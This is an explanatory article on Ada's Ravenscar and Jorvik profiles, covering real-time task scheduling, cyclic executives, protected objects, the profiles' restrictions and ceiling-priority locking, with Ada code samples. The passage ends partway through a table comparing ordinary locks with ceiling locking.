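# The Ravenscar and Jorvik profiles: restricted Ada tasking for analyzable concurrency

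## Concurrent programs with deadlines, and Ada's tasking features

Ravenscar and Jorvik are two standard subsets of the concurrency features of Ada, a programming language that dates from 1983 and is used mainly in large embedded systems where safety or security matters. Each is a profile, a named set of language restrictions and policies that a programmer switches on with one line in the program. A program under either profile can still run several activities at once, but it cannot use the features that make such programs hard to analyze, such as creating new activities during the run. Engineers can therefore work out before the program is used how long each activity may have to wait and whether it will finish in time. Ravenscar is older and stricter than Jorvik, which restores some of the excluded features for programs that do not need the most demanding kinds of analysis.

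### Several activities on one processor

A flight controller, the program that keeps an aircraft steady on autopilot, has jobs of very different urgency. It may have to read the gyroscopes and correct the attitude a hundred times a second, calculate the position less often, answer radio commands whenever they arrive, and write a log when the processor is otherwise idle. Because the jobs have different timing and a slow route calculation must not delay the next correction, it is more natural to write each job as a separate thread of control with its own priority than to combine them in one long sequence of instructions. Ada calls these threads tasks, and they take turns on the processor.

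Periodic tasks start a new round of work, called a release, at fixed intervals. Sporadic tasks start when an event occurs, such as the arrival of a radio command, and successive events are at least a stated time apart. *Real-Time Parallel Programming* (Pinho, 2023) distinguishes both from aperiodic activities, whose events have no minimum spacing. Without that spacing, too many events can arrive at once for any processor to handle, which makes it impossible to prove that the work will finish on time.

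A deadline is hard if missing it counts as a system failure, and soft if a late result still has some value. *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* (Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega, 2017) adds the firm deadline, which a task may occasionally miss, although a late result is worthless. A hard deadline can be long, because "hard" refers only to the consequence of missing it. To determine whether a task will meet its deadline, engineers need its worst-case execution time and its response time. The worst-case execution time is an upper bound on the processor time that one release needs when nothing disturbs it. The response time is the longest time from release to completion, including every delay that other tasks cause.

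Under preemptive fixed-priority scheduling, the scheduler always runs the ready task with the highest priority. If a higher-priority task becomes ready, the scheduler interrupts the running task and resumes it later. Urgent work therefore starts quickly, but a task can lose the processor between any two instructions, which can cause several kinds of fault.

A data race is unsynchronized access to the same variable by two tasks, at least one of which writes. Suppose a navigation task stores a new latitude but loses the processor before it stores the matching longitude. A steering task that then reads both values gets a position where the aircraft has never been. The usual protection is a lock, which lets only one task at a time use the shared data.

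Locks can themselves cause deadlock. If one task holds the radio's lock and needs the log's lock, while another holds the log's lock and needs the radio's, both wait forever. A lock deadlock is a circle of tasks in which each holds a resource that the next one needs. Tasks can also wait forever without any locks if each task in a circle waits for a signal that only the next one would send.

Priority inversion is a less obvious problem. Suppose a low-priority logging task holds a lock for 2 milliseconds. Halfway through, the attitude task, the most urgent in the system, preempts the logger, requests the same lock and has to wait. The logger needs only one more millisecond, but a medium-priority route planner becomes ready and runs first for 30 milliseconds. The attitude task therefore waits 31 milliseconds instead of one, and other medium-priority tasks could extend the wait without limit.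 Ravenscar solves this by raising a task's priority while it uses shared data.

Any of these faults can cause a missed deadline, as can overload or a task that runs longer than its programmer estimated. Tests don't reliably catch these problems, because the outcome depends on exactly when each preemption occurs. A test run covers one set of inputs and one sequence of events, as Burns and colleagues point out, whereas a property established by analysis holds for all inputs and sequences.

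### The cyclic executive

The older approach, the cyclic executive, uses no tasks. It is a single loop that calls procedures in a fixed order at times set by a clock. *The Cyclic Executive Model and Ada* (Baker and Shaw, 1988) describes each job by its execution time c, period p and deadline d, with c ≤ d ≤ p. The schedule repeats after a major cycle, whose length is the lowest common multiple of the periods. The major cycle is divided into shorter frames, usually of equal length, and a timer interrupt marks the start of each. If a job is too long for its frame, the programmer has to split it by hand.

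Baker's example has four jobs: A = (1, 10, 10), B = (3, 10, 10), C = (2, 20, 20) and D = (8, 20, 20). If the unit is a millisecond, A could be reading the gyroscopes, B correcting the attitude, C updating the position and D planning the route. A and B leave 6 units free in each 10-unit frame, which is too little for D, so the programmer splits D into D1, which takes 2 units, and D2, which takes 6.

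| Frame | Procedures, in order | Time used | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | A, B, C, D1 | 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 2 |
| 10 to 20 | A, B, D2 | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 | 0 |

Checking this schedule takes only addition. If the execution times are reliable upper bounds, every job meets its deadline in every cycle. Each procedure runs to completion before the next one starts, so the jobs can share variables without locks, which rules out lock deadlock.

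A small change can break this schedule. Suppose B grows from 3 units to 3.5. The total work is now 19 units out of 20, which still fits, but the second frame needs 10.5 units and overruns. The programmer then has to cut D in a different place, even though route planning has not changed.

Periods that do not divide one another neatly cause more work. Baker's other example has jobs of 1, 2 and 3 units with periods and deadlines of 14, 20 and 22. A frame of length m must hold the longest piece of work and must divide the major cycle. It must also be short enough that a complete frame fits between each release of a job and its deadline, which requires

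m + (m − gcd(m, p)) ≤ d

for every job, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The term in brackets is the longest time a newly released job can wait for the next frame to begin. Only frames of 4, 5 or 7 units pass. The major cycle is 1,540 units long, so even the 7-unit frame leads to a table of 220 frames for three small jobs. Finding a schedule is also NP-hard in general, meaning that the effort appears to grow exponentially in the worst case, though rules of thumb deal with most practical cases.

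Sporadic events also fit badly into the loop. Baker describes one remedy, which is to replace the event with a periodic job that polls for it often enough. Suppose an event needs 1 unit of processor time within 5 units of its arrival and recurs at most once every 100 units. Baker's formula gives the equivalent periodic job a period of 5, so the loop reserves a fifth of the processor for work that needs at most a hundredth of it.

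In *Ada and Cyclic Runtime Scheduling*, Hood attributed the high cost of maintaining such programs to the need to divide code by execution time instead of by function. The code for one function ends up spread over several frames, an engineer must know the entire system to understand any component, and a minor change can force engineers to retune the whole schedule. Overruns also cause problems. If the executive suspends an overrunning frame and finishes it later, other frames may read data that it has only half updated, so the program needs locks after all. If the executive terminates the frame instead, the data may stay half updated.

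Preemptive scheduling handles the same four jobs without splitting up their code. If A, B, C and D are tasks in descending order of priority, all released at time 0, A runs until 1, B until 4 and C until 6. D then runs for 4 units before A and B become ready again at 10. It resumes at 14 and finishes at 18, inside its deadline of 20. If B grows to 3.5 units, D finishes at 19, and D's code doesn't have to change. These figures ignore the time spent switching between tasks and assume that no task ever waits for a lock. Both matter in a real program, and the time spent waiting for locks is much harder to bound.

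### Tasking in full Ada

Ada has had tasks since its first version, as part of the language and not as calls to an operating system. A periodic task can look like this:

```ada
task Attitude_Control;

task body Attitude_Control is
   Next : Time := Clock;
begin
   loop
      Read_Gyros;
      Correct_Attitude;
      Next := Next + Milliseconds (10);
      delay until Next;
   end loop;
end Attitude_Control;
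```

The last statement of the loop suspends the task until an absolute time, here 10 milliseconds after the previous release.

Tasks can communicate directly, by rendezvous. An entry is an operation on which a caller may have to wait until a condition holds. One task calls an entry of another, which executes an accept statement for it, and whichever gets there first waits for the other. With a select statement a task can wait for several such calls at once, or stop waiting after a time:

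```ada
select
   accept Write (M : in Message) do
      Copy := M;
   end Write;
   Save (Copy);
or
   delay 5.0;
   Save (Heartbeat);
end select;
```

A logging task that runs this code saves a message if another task calls `Write` within five seconds, and otherwise records that it is still running. Other forms of `select` limit how long a caller waits, or abandon a running computation when an event occurs.

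Tasks can also communicate through a protected object, which is shared data with operations that Ada runs under mutual exclusion. Its entries have barriers, Boolean conditions that open or close them:

```ada
protected Position is
   procedure Put (F : in Fix);
   entry Take (F : out Fix);
private
   Latest : Fix;
   Fresh  : Boolean := False;
end Position;

protected body Position is
   procedure Put (F : in Fix) is
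   begin
      Latest := F;
      Fresh  := True;
   end Put;

   entry Take (F : out Fix) when Fresh is
   begin
      F     := Latest;
      Fresh := False;
   end Take;
end Position;
```

A task that calls `Take` when there is no fresh position waits until another task calls `Put`. The navigation task can no longer expose a new latitude with an old longitude, because no other task can access `Latest` while `Put` is running.

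A requeue statement sends a waiting caller on to another queue. A protected object for the radio might sort its callers by urgency:

```ada
entry Send (M : in Message) when True is
begin
   if M.Urgent then
      requeue Send_Now;
   else
      requeue Send_Later;
   end if;
end Send;
```

This is invisible to the calling task, which makes one call to `Send` and continues only when the second entry has handled the message.

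Finally, one task can end another:

```ada
abort Route_Planner;
```

The route planner need not stop immediately. Under the rules in the Ada Reference Manual's *Abort of a Task*, it first finishes any protected-object operation or clean-up code it is running. Otherwise, it may continue until it reaches one of a list of points, such as the start of an entry call or delay. The abort also applies to all tasks that depend on the route planner, in an order the language does not specify.

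### Why a program free to use all of this resists timing analysis

To bound a task's response time, an engineer must know which other tasks can compete for the processor, how often each is released, how long each release runs, and how long the task can wait for the others. In full Ada, any of these can depend on what happens at run time.

When a control task calls `Send` with a routine message, the call moves to `Send_Later`, and its delay then depends on the number of calls ahead of it. That number depends on how many tasks use the radio. A program in full Ada can create tasks while it runs, perhaps one for each aircraft that comes into range, so the number of tasks may depend on the traffic. Even if the engineer knew the number of tasks, they would have to trace every requeue to find out which event releases the caller.

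A task that calls the logging task waits until the logger reaches its select statement, and by then other tasks may be waiting on other entries. The queuing policy determines which call the logger accepts first. If two delays in one select statement expire together, the default policy in the Ada Reference Manual's *Select Statements* is to choose between them arbitrarily. If a task aborts the logger, the processor time the logger still uses depends on how far it had got.

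A careful programmer could use most of these features predictably, for instance by keeping a queue to three callers and proving that it never grows longer. But a general analysis tool has to allow for every program the language permits, and Burns and colleagues judge that analyzing programs with unrestricted rendezvous, select and abort is infeasible at present. They add that many tasking operations may have no upper bound on their execution time, so the analysis may lack the bounds it needs as input.

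The full feature set also complicates the run-time system, the linked library that implements tasks, delays and protected objects. The library's complexity and large number of possible states make it very hard for a compiler vendor to assemble the evidence required for certification at the highest level. Support for abort also makes code larger and slower, even in programs that contain no abort statement, according to AdaCore's *An Introduction to Jorvik, the New Tasking Profile in Ada 2022* (2021).

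Designers of critical systems therefore had to choose between a fixed loop, which was analyzable but hard to change, and a tasking model that was pleasant to program with but could not be analyzed. The subsets of Ada 83 intended for high-integrity software left tasking out entirely. By the 1990s, scheduling theory could check hard deadlines under preemptive priorities if tasks interacted only in restricted ways, but there was not yet agreement on what the restrictions should be.

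### From the Ravenscar workshop to the current standard

That agreement came in April 1997 at the eighth International Real-Time Ada Workshop, in the Yorkshire village of Ravenscar. Two position papers led to a long discussion of tasking profiles, and by the end the participants had defined a profile almost identical to the present one. The ninth workshop, in March 1999, clarified the definition and added suspension objects, which are simple signals that one task waits on until another sets them. The tenth, in September 2000, made only small changes. Burns summarized the outcome of the three meetings in *The Ravenscar Profile*. The profile was then still only a de facto standard, though at least two full implementations existed.

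After the tenth workshop, the participants sent the profile to the group that maintains the Ada language, and in April 2002 the eleventh workshop agreed on the formal text. The profile became part of the revised standard, Ada 2005. In *Ada 2005 for High-Integrity Systems*, written shortly before that revision, Ruiz counted the standardization of Ravenscar among its most important achievements. Standardization required compiler vendors to support the profile.

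Jorvik began as an extended profile that AdaCore, the company behind the Ada compiler GNAT, developed and deployed in 2016. It relaxed or replaced a handful of Ravenscar's restrictions. AdaCore presented the design at the Ada-Europe conference in 2017, and with some refinements it became part of Ada 2022 under the name Jorvik, the Viking name for York, which is not far from Ravenscar. Both profiles remain in the standard, since AdaCore intended Jorvik for real-time and embedded programs that don't need stringent certification and still recommends Ravenscar for those that do.

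Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega first published the explanatory guide in 2003, at the request of the ISO group responsible for high-integrity uses of Ada. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, issued a version as a Technical Report in 2005. In January 2025 they replaced it with a Technical Specification, *Guidance for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile*. The new edition adopts a newer notation for properties such as a task's priority. More importantly, it now covers multicore processors, provided that each task is statically assigned to a core.

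## What Ravenscar forbids and what each restriction buys

A programmer selects the profile by adding one line to the program:

```ada
pragma Profile (Ravenscar);
```

The Ada Reference Manual's *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles* defines the Ravenscar profile as a set of three policies and 26 restrictions. The `FIFO_Within_Priorities` policy runs the highest-priority ready task, and runs tasks of equal priority in the order they became ready. `Ceiling_Locking` raises a task's priority while it uses a protected object, which bounds priority inversion. `Detect_Blocking` makes it an error for a task to suspend itself while inside a protected object.

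Burns and colleagues group the restrictions by the kind of uncertainty they eliminate, and the table follows that grouping with small changes. `No_Dependence` bars the program from using the library package named in the restriction.

| What the rules fix | Restrictions |
|---|---|
| The set of tasks | `No_Task_Hierarchy`, `No_Task_Allocators`, `No_Task_Termination`, `No_Specific_Termination_Handlers`, `No_Abort_Statements`, `No_Dynamic_Priorities`, `No_Dynamic_Attachment`, `No_Local_Timing_Events`, `No_Dynamic_CPU_Assignment` |
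| Communication | `Max_Task_Entries => 0`, `No_Select_Statements`, `No_Local_Protected_Objects`, `No_Protected_Type_Allocators` |
| Memory | `No_Implicit_Heap_Allocations`; `No_Dependence` on `Ada.Task_Attributes` |
| The moment of release | `Max_Protected_Entries => 1`, `Max_Entry_Queue_Length => 1`, `Simple_Barriers`, `No_Requeue_Statements`, `No_Relative_Delay`; `No_Dependence` on `Ada.Synchronous_Barriers`, `Ada.Asynchronous_Task_Control` and `Ada.Calendar` |
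| The size of the run-time system | `No_Dependence` on `Ada.Execution_Time.Group_Budgets`, `Ada.Execution_Time.Timers` and `System.Multiprocessors.Dispatching_Domains` |

Some of these rules serve purposes other than meeting deadlines. AdaCore's *Predefined Profiles* lists four uses for Ravenscar: hard real-time software, safety-critical software that needs certification, software that needs formal verification, and embedded software with little memory. A rule that matters for one use may be unnecessary for another.

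The profile line takes no arguments, so it means the same with every compiler. The April 2002 workshop considered adding an argument to let programmers choose a different scheduling policy. SIGAda, the ACM's Ada interest group, recorded 2 votes for that idea and 11 for giving any variant its own name.

### A fixed set of tasks

Ravenscar rejects code that creates a task for each new aircraft:

```ada
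task type Tracker;
type Tracker_Access is access Tracker;

procedure Contact_Appears is
   Newest : Tracker_Access;
begin
   Newest := new Tracker;   --  rejected: No_Task_Allocators
end Contact_Appears;
```

The keyword `new` creates an object while the program runs. Declaring the tracker as a local object of the procedure would not help, because `No_Task_Hierarchy` allows tasks only at library level, the outermost level of the program, where objects exist for the whole run. With both rules, an engineer can read the complete set of tasks from the source code, however heavy the air traffic is.

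Ravenscar also treats task termination as an error, because the program cannot create a replacement and a task that stops silently leaves its work undone. A task with nothing left to do waits for an event that never comes. Full Ada lets a programmer attach a handler to the termination of a particular task, but `No_Specific_Termination_Handlers` leaves only one fall-back handler for the whole program. `No_Abort_Statements` prevents one task from aborting another, so nobody has to work out how much processor time an aborted task still uses.

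A list of tasks would be of little use if their priorities could change. `No_Dynamic_Priorities` makes the compiler reject calls such as `Set_Priority (5)`. A task keeps its original priority except while it is inside a protected object, and protected objects keep their ceiling priorities, so the engineer knows which tasks can preempt which.

Interrupts also compete for the processor. An interrupt is a hardware signal that makes the processor leave its current code and run a handler. A radio might send one when it receives a byte, for example. `No_Dynamic_Attachment` prevents the program from attaching or detaching handlers as it runs, so the programmer ties each handler to its interrupt in the declaration of a library-level protected object. `No_Local_Timing_Events` requires timing events, which make the run-time system call a procedure at a set time, to be declared at library level too.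 `No_Dynamic_CPU_Assignment` fixes the processor core each task runs on. All tasks run on the same core unless the programmer specifies otherwise.

### Fixed communication

Ravenscar rules out the rendezvous. A logging task that relies on it breaks two rules:

```ada
task Logger is
   entry Write (M : in Message);   --  rejected: Max_Task_Entries => 0
end Logger;

task body Logger is
begin
   loop
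      select                       --  rejected: No_Select_Statements
         accept Write (M : in Message) do
            Copy := M;
         end Write;
         Save (Copy);
      or
         delay until Next_Heartbeat;
         Save (Heartbeat);
      end select;
   end loop;
end Logger;
```

An engineer would have to analyze every path through the logger's code to bound how long a task that calls `Write` could wait. Ravenscar tasks communicate only through shared objects, which can be protected objects, suspension objects, or atomic variables (variables the hardware reads or writes in a single step). A task can log a message by calling a protected procedure that stores it, and then continue without waiting for the logger.

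The ban on select statements also removes timeouts, so a task that calls an entry must wait until the entry opens. This is a loss, but it makes some reasoning easier. Burns and colleagues describe a protected object that releases two tasks together after checking that both are waiting. The method is safe under Ravenscar because, unlike in full Ada, neither task can withdraw its call after the check.

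The set of protected objects is fixed too:

```ada
procedure Plan_Route is
   protected Progress is   --  rejected: No_Local_Protected_Objects
      procedure Advance;
   private
      Done : Natural := 0;
   end Progress;
   ...
```

`No_Protected_Type_Allocators` similarly stops a program from creating protected objects with `new`. Programmers lose little, because an object that only one task can reach needs no protection. The restriction gives the analysis a complete list of the places where one task can block another.

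### Bounded memory

An Ada program uses `new` to take memory from the heap, a pool it can draw on while it runs. A compiler may also use the heap for operations that contain no `new`, and then an engineer cannot tell from the source code how much memory the program needs. `No_Implicit_Heap_Allocations` forbids this hidden use. The operations that would need it vary by compiler. For GNAT, GNU's *implementation defined characteristics* lists only task creation.

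The package `Ada.Task_Attributes` is a less obvious case. It lets a program give every task an extra variable, such as a counter for failed attempts:

```ada
with Ada.Task_Attributes;   --  rejected: No_Dependence
package Retry_Count is
   new Ada.Task_Attributes (Attribute => Natural, Initial_Value => 0);
```

These variables are created at run time and may need heap memory. A compiler could limit their number and reserve a fixed amount of space for them, but Burns and colleagues consider the feature incompatible with a static program.

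The fixed set of tasks does more to bound memory than either rule. Each task needs a stack to hold its local variables and record its procedure calls. Because every task is known from the source, the program can reserve all the stacks by the end of elaboration, Ada's term for the start-up phase. AdaCore says that removing the rule on implicit heap use would not affect timing analysis. Ravenscar includes the rule to support certification and verification.

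### One entry, one waiting task, one Boolean

The rules on protected objects are the most unusual part of the profile. Here is a radio object in full Ada that has room for eight outgoing messages:

```ada
protected Radio is
   procedure Buffer_Cleared;
   entry Send_Urgent  (M : in Message);
   entry Send_Routine (M : in Message);   --  rejected: Max_Protected_Entries => 1
private
   Free_Slots : Natural := 8;
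end Radio;

protected body Radio is
   procedure Buffer_Cleared is
   begin
      Free_Slots := 8;
   end Buffer_Cleared;

   entry Send_Urgent (M : in Message)
      when Free_Slots > 0 is              --  rejected: Simple_Barriers
   begin
      Store (M);
      Free_Slots := Free_Slots - 1;
   end Send_Urgent;
   ...
```

Suppose the buffer is full and eight tasks are waiting to send. The radio then empties its buffer, and a ninth task calls `Buffer_Cleared`. Before any other task can use the object, the run-time system has to evaluate the barriers again and carry out the calls that can now proceed. The ninth task may do this work, since GNAT may run an entry on any convenient thread. In that case, if `Buffer_Cleared` takes 5 microseconds and each entry takes 20, the call takes 5 + 8 × 20 = 165 microseconds, plus the time to evaluate the barriers. With three tasks waiting, it would take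 65 plus the barrier time. The execution time of a one-line procedure thus depends on how many other tasks are waiting.

`Max_Entry_Queue_Length => 1` allows only one task to wait on an entry at a time. In the example, at most two tasks can then wait, one on each entry, so a call to `Buffer_Cleared` takes at most 5 + 2 × 20 = 45 microseconds plus the time to evaluate the barriers. A waiting task also never has another call ahead of it in its queue. Any number of tasks may call the entry, as long as no more than one is waiting on it at once. A protected object can also have any number of procedures and functions, called by any number of tasks, so many tasks can still share data.

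With two entries, the barriers of `Send_Urgent` and `Send_Routine` open together when the buffer empties, and the run-time system has to choose which call to serve first. `Max_Protected_Entries => 1` removes that choice. Only one task can then wait on the whole object, which lowers the limit for `Buffer_Cleared` to 25 microseconds plus the time for the barrier. With at most one caller waiting, Ada's queuing policies are also irrelevant.

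`Simple_Barriers` concerns the cost of checking whether an entry is open. In full Ada a barrier can be any Boolean expression, including a function call:

```ada
entry Send (M : in Message) when Signal_Strength (Antenna) > Minimum is
```

In full Ada, an entry barrier can call a function, which might take a long time, raise an exception or change a variable. Changing a variable is especially troublesome because, as AdaCore notes, Ada does not specify how many times the run-time system evaluates a barrier. Ravenscar limits a barrier to a static expression, whose value the compiler can work out, or the name of a Boolean stored in the protected object. Reading a stored Boolean takes a short, fixed time and cannot fail. In Ada 2022, the Boolean may also be part of a record or array in the object, such as `Status.Ready`, according to the Ada Reference Manual's *Tasking Restrictions*.

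To keep a more complex condition, the programmer calculates it in advance and stores the result:

```ada
procedure Buffer_Cleared is
begin
   Free_Slots := 8;
   Has_Room   := True;
end Buffer_Cleared;

entry Send (M : in Message) when Has_Room is
begin
   Store (M);
   Free_Slots := Free_Slots - 1;
   Has_Room   := Free_Slots > 0;
end Send;
```

The comparison now runs as ordinary code inside an operation whose execution time the engineer has to bound anyway. However, if the programmer forgets to update `Has_Room` in one of the operations, a task can wait forever even when the buffer is empty. In full Ada, the barrier `Free_Slots > 0` cannot become outdated in this way.

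Three other bans keep the moment of release predictable. With `No_Requeue_Statements`, the engineer does not have to trace a caller through several queues. The profile also bans the package `Ada.Asynchronous_Task_Control`, which would let one task suspend another at any point in its execution, and `Ada.Synchronous_Barriers`, which holds a group of tasks until enough have arrived and then releases them all. The original Ada 2012 text allowed `Ada.Synchronous_Barriers` in Ravenscar, but a later correction banned it. *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles*, in an annotated edition of the Ada Reference Manual, explains that the package broke a basic principle of the profile, that each waiting point may hold and release only one task.

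### Why `delay until` stays and `delay` goes

Ada has two delay statements. `delay` suspends a task for a length of time, and `delay until` suspends it until a point in time. Suppose the attitude task should run every 10 milliseconds and its work takes 3. With a relative delay it might look like this:

```ada
loop
   Read_Gyros;
   Correct_Attitude;
   delay 0.010;   --  rejected: No_Relative_Delay
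end loop;
```

The delay begins only after the work ends, so a cycle takes 13 milliseconds, and longer if other tasks preempt this one. A more careful programmer might subtract the time already used:

```ada
delay To_Duration (Next - Clock);   --  also rejected
```

Calculating a relative delay until the next release works unless another task preempts at the wrong moment. Suppose a task finishes its work at 13 milliseconds and its next release is due at 20, so it calculates a delay of 7 milliseconds. Before it can suspend itself, a higher-priority task preempts it for 4 milliseconds. The delay then runs from 17 to 24 and ends 4 milliseconds late, and the size of this error depends on unpredictable preemption.

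With `delay until Next`, the task passes the time 20 to the run-time system instead of the difference 7. A preemption before the suspension does no harm, because the wake-up time is still 20. The task becomes ready at 20, or immediately if that time has passed, subject to the precision of the clock.

Ravenscar also forbids the whole `Ada.Calendar` package, even for harmless uses such as putting the date on a log message. The package has to represent dates over about 200 years, so its clock is generally much coarser than the one in `Ada.Real_Time`. The standard doesn't require the calendar clock to be monotonic either, so it may run backward.

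### A simpler run-time system

Forbidding abort, requeue, nested tasks and entry queues also means the run-time system needs less code and has fewer possible states. GCC's *Pragma Profile* explains that choosing Ravenscar in GNAT automatically selects a simpler and more efficient tasking library.

The main purpose of the remaining bans is to keep that library small. One of them excludes timers that react when a task uses too much processor time:

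```ada
with Ada.Execution_Time.Timers;   --  rejected: No_Dependence
```

Such a timer could run a recovery procedure when a task exceeded its assumed worst-case execution time. `Ada.Execution_Time.Group_Budgets` would do the same for a group of tasks that share an allowance. A Ravenscar run-time system can measure a task's execution time, but it doesn't have to call a handler when the task exceeds a limit. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to write programs that recover from timing errors. The profile gives up a defense against wrong execution-time estimates, which the timing analysis relies on. The third excluded package, `System.Multiprocessors.Dispatching_Domains`, divides processors into groups for scheduling, which makes programs hard to analyze at present.

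### The two standard patterns

What remains is enough for both kinds of task that timing analysis handles. A periodic task waits for a point in time, does its work and calculates the next point:

```ada
Start_Time : constant Time := Clock;

task Attitude_Control with Priority => 20;

task body Attitude_Control is
   Period : constant Time_Span := Milliseconds (10);
   Next   : Time := Start_Time;
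begin
   loop
      delay until Next;
      Read_Gyros;
      Correct_Attitude;
      Next := Next + Period;
   end loop;
end Attitude_Control;
```

The work between one delay and the next may call protected procedures but should not contain any other wait. If all periodic tasks use the same `Start_Time`, the programmer can also control the order in which they run. In an example from Burns and colleagues, two tasks have a period of 200 microseconds, and the second starts 70 microseconds after the first. If the analysis shows that the first always finishes within 70 microseconds, the second can use its results without waiting for a signal.

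A sporadic task waits for an event instead. In the next example, `Commands` is a protected object with a procedure `Put`, which stores a radio command and sets a Boolean, and an entry `Take`, which waits for that Boolean, returns the command and clears it:

```ada
task Command_Handler with Priority => 14;

task body Command_Handler is
   Separation : constant Time_Span := Milliseconds (50);
   Earliest   : Time;
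   C          : Command;
begin
   loop
      Commands.Take (C);
      Earliest := Clock + Separation;
      Carry_Out (C);
      delay until Earliest;
   end loop;
end Command_Handler;
```

The final delay prevents the handler from starting a new command within 50 milliseconds of the last one, so its demand on the processor stays within the limit. Without the delay, a faulty radio could release the task more often than the timing analysis assumes.

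However, the limit can cause the program to lose data. Suppose commands arrive at 0, 20 and 40 milliseconds, and each takes 5 milliseconds to carry out. The handler finishes the first command at 5 milliseconds and waits until 50. By then the third command has overwritten the second, because `Commands` has room for only one. A program that must not lose commands needs a larger buffer inside the protected object. The engineer also needs a separate bound on how often interrupts occur, because an interrupt handler that calls `Put` still runs for every interrupt, regardless of the delay.

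When an event carries no data, a suspension object can replace `Commands`. The sporadic task calls `Suspend_Until_True`, and another task or an interrupt handler releases it with `Set_True`.

### When a violation comes to light

Most violations prevent the program from being built. The Ada Reference Manual's *Pragma Restrictions and Pragma Profile* distinguishes requirements on a program's source code from requirements on its behavior. A tool checks the source code before the program runs, normally in every unit, including libraries. AdaCore's *Standard and Implementation Defined Restrictions* describes how GNAT does this. Under the profile, the source may not contain the keywords `select` or `requeue`.

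Earlier versions of some rules banned only calls to certain operations, such as those that attach interrupt handlers, so a programmer could get around them by renaming the operation or calling it through a pointer. Since Ada 2012, these rules have banned any use of the operation's name.

Violations can be hard to fix even when they are reported early. AdaCore's coding guideline *Use the Ravenscar Profile* rates the effort of correcting them as high, since a program that relies on the excluded features can be difficult to adapt. Changing `delay` to `delay until` affects a few lines, but replacing a rendezvous may mean redesigning how tasks communicate.

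Only two of the 26 restrictions, those on queue length and task termination, apply to the program's behavior at run time. The two bans on allocators also occasionally need a run-time check, and the locking and blocking policies add further checks.

| Violation during the run | Result |
|---|---|
| A second task has to wait on an entry | `Program_Error` in the second caller |
| A second task tries to wait on a suspension object | `Program_Error` in the second caller |
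| A task calls a protected object whose ceiling is below the task's priority | `Program_Error` in the caller |
| A task suspends itself inside a protected object | `Program_Error`, except when the wait occurs in the operating system or in code from another language |
| `new` creates an object whose exact type is unknown until run time, and it contains a task or protected object | `Program_Error` |
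| A task terminates | Left to the implementation |

The queue rule is the easiest to break unnoticed. If two tasks call `Commands.Take` but never wait at the same time during testing, the program compiles and passes its tests, then raises the exception the first time both have to wait together. A stricter rule, allowing only one task to call each entry, would let a tool find the fault before the program runs. Ravenscar does not include that rule, but SPARK, an Ada subset with tools for proving properties of programs, adds checks of this kind.

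If the second caller has no handler for `Program_Error`, its task terminates, which breaks another rule. Compiler vendors must document what happens next. Burns and colleagues list three possibilities: the task may end silently, stay permanently just short of termination, or run a termination handler. If the program has a fall-back handler, the standard recommends calling it when the first task tries to terminate. GNU describes such execution in GNAT as erroneous, which means the language no longer limits the program's behavior.

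GNAT's documentation is not fully consistent about the other run-time rules. Sourceware's *Implementation Defined Characteristics* describes execution as erroneous after any violation the compiler could not detect, but AdaCore's entry on queue length specifies `Program_Error`, as the standard requires.

### What the profile leaves alone

Ravenscar restricts tasking and has almost nothing to say about the sequential code inside each task. A compiler accepts the following task under the profile:

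```ada
Latitude, Longitude : Degrees;   --  Steering reads both

task body Navigator is
   Next : Time := Start_Time;
begin
   loop
      delay until Next;
      while Error > Tolerance loop
         Refine (Estimate, Error);
      end loop;
      History   := new Fix'(Estimate);
      Latitude  := Estimate.Latitude;
      Longitude := Estimate.Longitude;
      Next      := Next + Milliseconds (100);
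   end loop;
end Navigator;
```

The `while` loop has no limit on its repetitions, so the task has no known worst-case execution time. `Refine` might also call itself, which would make the task's stack needs unknown. Ada has a separate restriction, `No_Recursion`, but GNAT doesn't check it and treats a violation as erroneous execution. Engineers have to bound loops and calls through coding rules or other analysis tools.

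The statement with `new` allocates heap memory in every cycle. Ravenscar bans heap allocations that the compiler adds implicitly, but it allows this explicit one, so the program can still run out of memory. A project can add `No_Allocators`, which bans `new` entirely, or `No_Standard_Allocators_After_Elaboration`, which allows allocation from the standard heap only during start-up.

The assignments to `Latitude` and `Longitude` are a data race, because the steering task can preempt the task making them after the first assignment and before the second. Burns and colleagues write that access to shared data under the profile is intended to be protected or atomic, but the definition does not require a compiler to detect violations.

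Exceptions also remain possible, including those unrelated to tasking, such as division by zero. An unhandled exception stops a sequential program, which someone is likely to notice. In a program with several tasks, it may end just one of them, or cut short an interrupt handler, while everything else keeps running. The `No_Exceptions` restriction removes exception handlers and Ada's normal run-time checks, so an error that would have raised an exception leads to undefined behavior instead. Burns and colleagues recommend it only for programs in which analysis has shown that no check can fail.

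By default, a task can start running before the rest of the program has finished its elaboration, so it may read a variable that has no value yet. Adding `pragma Partition_Elaboration_Policy (Sequential)` holds back all tasks and interrupt handlers until elaboration is complete. This pragma is closely related to Ravenscar but not part of it.

Finally, a program can follow every rule and still have a structure that timing analysis cannot handle:

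```ada
loop
   delay until Next;
   Start_Radar_Sweep;
   Suspend_Until_True (Sweep_Done);
   Plot_Contacts;
   Next := Next + Milliseconds (500);
end loop;
```

The analysis assumes that each task has a single release event, after which it finishes its work without suspending itself. The radar task waits twice in each cycle, and the time of the second release depends on the radar. The delay in `Command_Handler` is acceptable because it comes after the work and only postpones the next release. The radar task needs to be split into a periodic task that starts the sweep and a sporadic task that plots the contacts.

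## Ceiling priorities: how locking avoids deadlock on one processor

Ravenscar's `Ceiling_Locking` policy raises a task's priority while the task is inside a protected object. This bounds priority inversion and, on a single processor, makes deadlock on locks impossible. Tasks can still wait forever for each other's signals.

### Priority inversion in numbers

A logger with priority 5 enters a shared object at time 0 and needs it for 3 milliseconds. The attitude task, with priority 20, becomes ready at 1 millisecond and immediately needs the same object for 1 millisecond. At 2 milliseconds, a route planner with priority 10 becomes ready. It runs for 10 milliseconds and never uses the object.

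| Time (ms) | With an ordinary lock | With ceiling locking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Logger uses the object | Logger uses the object |
| 1 to 2 | Attitude task requests the lock and has to wait; logger continues | Logger continues; attitude task is ready but cannot preempt it |
| 2 to 3 | Planner preempts the logger | Logger finishes with the object |
| 3 to 4 | Planner | Attitude task uses the object |
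| 4 to 12 | Planner | Planner |
| 12 to 13 | Logger finishes with the object | Planner |
| 13 to 14 | Attitude task uses the object | Planner |

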